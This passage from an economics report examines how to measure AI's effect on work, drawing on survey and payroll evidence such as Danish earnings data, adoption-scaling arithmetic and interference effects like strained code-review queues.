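By these figures, only about 6% of workers saved more than four hours, but Lazer and colleagues found 9% saving at least eight. A few months' growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Lazer and colleagues used a panel of online volunteers, weighted to match the population, and such panels may attract people who like technology. The Census also asked about a single week, when some regular users will have saved little time.

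The average time saved is hard to estimate from the Census data because the top bracket, which holds 6% of workers, has no upper limit. If those workers saved five hours each, the average saving is 0.7 hours per worker, and if they saved ten, it is 1.0. Both estimates use the middle of each closed bracket and assume that people whom AI slowed down lost an hour. They equal about 1.8% and 2.5% of a 40-hour week, below and above the 2.2% from the other survey.

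### Danish earnings and hours

Payroll records avoid the problems of self-reported time savings, but they don't measure time saved. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, teaching and accounting. In late 2024, about 64% had used a chatbot for work, 35% used one weekly and 16% daily. Users reported saving about 3% of their working hours.

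The encouraged users earned about 9% more than workers who neither used chatbots nor had an employer who encouraged it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that this gap existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They therefore compared how each group's earnings changed after the release, and found almost no difference between users and non-users. Their confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours. The tighter 1% limit that people still quote comes from the earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025).

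Because workers choose whether to use chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workers whose employers encouraged use with workers whose employers did not. About 43% of workers were encouraged, and they were 36 percentage points more likely than the others to have used a chatbot. Encouragement was not randomly assigned, but firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within occupations. Encouraged workers' earnings changed no differently from other workers' earnings, and workplaces that encouraged use did not grow or shrink relative to others.

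This comparison resembles an ITT analysis because it includes encouraged workers who ignored the encouragement. If encouragement truly raised earnings by 2%, and did so only through the additional users, the effect on each of them would be about 5.5% (2 ÷ 0.36). That assumption, the exclusion restriction, is doubtful because many employers that encouraged use also bought a company chatbot or provided training, and either could change how people work without making them users.

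The results exclude some plausible claims and leave others open:

- **Pay.** If users' pay had risen by the full 3% they said they saved, the study would probably have detected it. If a third of the saving had reached their pay, the effect would be 1%, which is within the confidence interval.
- **Heavy users.** About a quarter of users used chatbots daily. If only they gained, their earnings could have risen by 8% without moving the average for all users by more than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change among daily users either, but estimates for a smaller group are less precise.
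- **Hours.** Among users who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks. Someone who finishes one task early and starts another works the same number of hours, so stable hours are compatible with real savings.
- **Output.** The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022. They could not test whether firms with more AI use produced more or earned higher profits.
- **Later tools.** The records end in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

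The study gives firmer evidence about jobs for young people. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in several of these occupations, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimates rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces. Because only 43% of workplaces encouraged use, an effect of that size could account for at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of an overall fall of about 0.6. The calculation does not cover firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they had adopted it.

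Hours worked in a person's latest occupation did change. By December 2024, they had risen by about 4% of a full-time job for users relative to non-users. Chatbots may have helped people move into new occupations, or people who had just moved may have found chatbots especially useful. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that the data fit both explanations.

### Why growth in adoption does not multiply the effect

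A trial's estimate applies to its compliers, and people who start using AI later may gain less. Multiplying the effect on today's users by a forecast of adoption could therefore overstate the gain across a workforce.

Suppose the hours that employees could save each week range evenly from six down to zero, and that those who gain most adopt AI first. When 40% of employees use AI, users save an average of 4.8 hours each. Doubling adoption to 80% would raise the total saving by only half, because the next 40% would save an average of 2.4 hours each. The average saving across all employees would then be 2.9 hours. A planner who assumed that new users would save as much as the early ones might predict 3.8 hours (0.80 × 4.8).

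Humlum and Vestergaard use a model of this kind, in which workers adopt a chatbot if its benefits to them exceed its costs. Lowering those costs brings in people who benefit less. In their survey, employer encouragement alone was associated with a 35-point increase in the share of workers who had used a chatbot, yet users were also about nine points more likely to report saving time. Under the model, this implies that encouragement made chatbots more useful as well as more common. It could also mean that people whose employers praise AI give more favourable answers.

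As AI use spreads through a workforce, the kind of work it is used for changes. At the software company that set out to double its output, He and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised developers' pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. If developers start by using AI on newer projects, the gain there will poorly predict the gain on older ones. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so the code's age may not explain the difference.

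Better tools have the opposite effect, since an improved model can help with work that its predecessor could not. In the US data from The FRED Blog and Bick and colleagues, the share of work hours that AI saved rose from 1.4% in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of hours assisted also grew by about half, so people reported saving about 0.34 hours per hour of use at both dates. Improvements in the tools may have offset smaller benefits among later users and tasks. People may also apply the same rule of thumb each time they estimate how much time AI saves, in which case the stable ratio would be weak evidence of either effect.

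### When one person's AI use changes a colleague's work

AI can change the work of people who never use it. In the Danish survey, 4% of non-users reported new work because of chatbots. Among teachers who had never used one, 10% did, largely because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* describes American workers who now give AI a task they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Higher expectations can also spread to non-users. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers in places where almost everyone uses AI say their employer now expects more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few people use it.

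Statisticians call such effects on other people *interference*. Randomly assigning individuals doesn't remove it, because people who got the tool still work with people who didn't.

Suppose ten programmers each submit five changes a week, and their reviewers can approve 50 a week. In a trial, five of the programmers get an AI assistant and begin submitting eight changes each. The reviewers now receive 65 changes a week but still approve only 50. They take the changes in random order, so they approve about 77% of each programmer's changes.

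| | Submitted per programmer | Approved per programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial, everyone | 5 | 5.0 |
| During the trial, with AI | 8 | 6.2 |
| During the trial, without AI | 5 | 3.8 |
| Afterwards, if everyone gets AI | 8 | 5.0 |

The trial finds that AI raises approved output by 60%. But the team approves 50 changes a week throughout the trial, because the programmers with AI have taken places in the review queue from their colleagues. Giving everyone the assistant won't raise approved output until the firm can review more changes.

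Review queues have grown in practice. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to approval. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common.

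The automated reviewers at this company checked everyone's code, including that of developers who weren't using AI, so comparing developers within the same month cannot detect the reviewers' effect. He and colleagues therefore estimate that output per developer with AI was between about 1.5 times the earlier level, if AI caused none of the increase that all developers shared, and 2.09 times, if AI caused all of it. This range assumes that AI did not slow everyone down in a way that other changes hid.

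Tools for reviewers can affect contributors too. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), outside contributors to open-source projects submitted more pull requests in the first months after a project adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, but later contributed less than a control group. Measuring only the time the project's owners saved would miss this loss. At the level of whole projects, a study of GitHub Copilot summarised in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found 5.9% more code contributions but 8% more time spent on coordination.

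Interference can also make AI look less useful than it is. If a programmer with an AI assistant finishes early and helps a colleague in the control group, both produce more, and the difference between them shrinks.

Researchers can capture effects within a team by randomly assigning whole teams, so that either everyone in a team has the tool or nobody does. They can also vary the share of each team that gets it. They can then measure the effect on colleagues by comparing people without the tool in partly equipped teams with people in teams where nobody has it, as the Chinese hospital trial did with its physicians. Such trials need more participants than trials that randomise individuals, for the same reason that randomising people takes more participants than randomising tasks. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' outcomes, they need 1.9 times as many (1 + 9 × 0.1).

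Even then, the effects may reach beyond the team or the firm. Humlum and Vestergaard give the example of a firm that adopts AI and expands by hiring workers from competitors that have not adopted it. Comparing the two kinds of firm would count each of these workers twice, as a job gained at one and a job lost at the other, although total employment has not changed. They think such effects were small in Denmark up to 2024, because firms that encouraged chatbot use did not grow faster than the rest and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Their reasoning does not apply where AI changes how fast firms grow.
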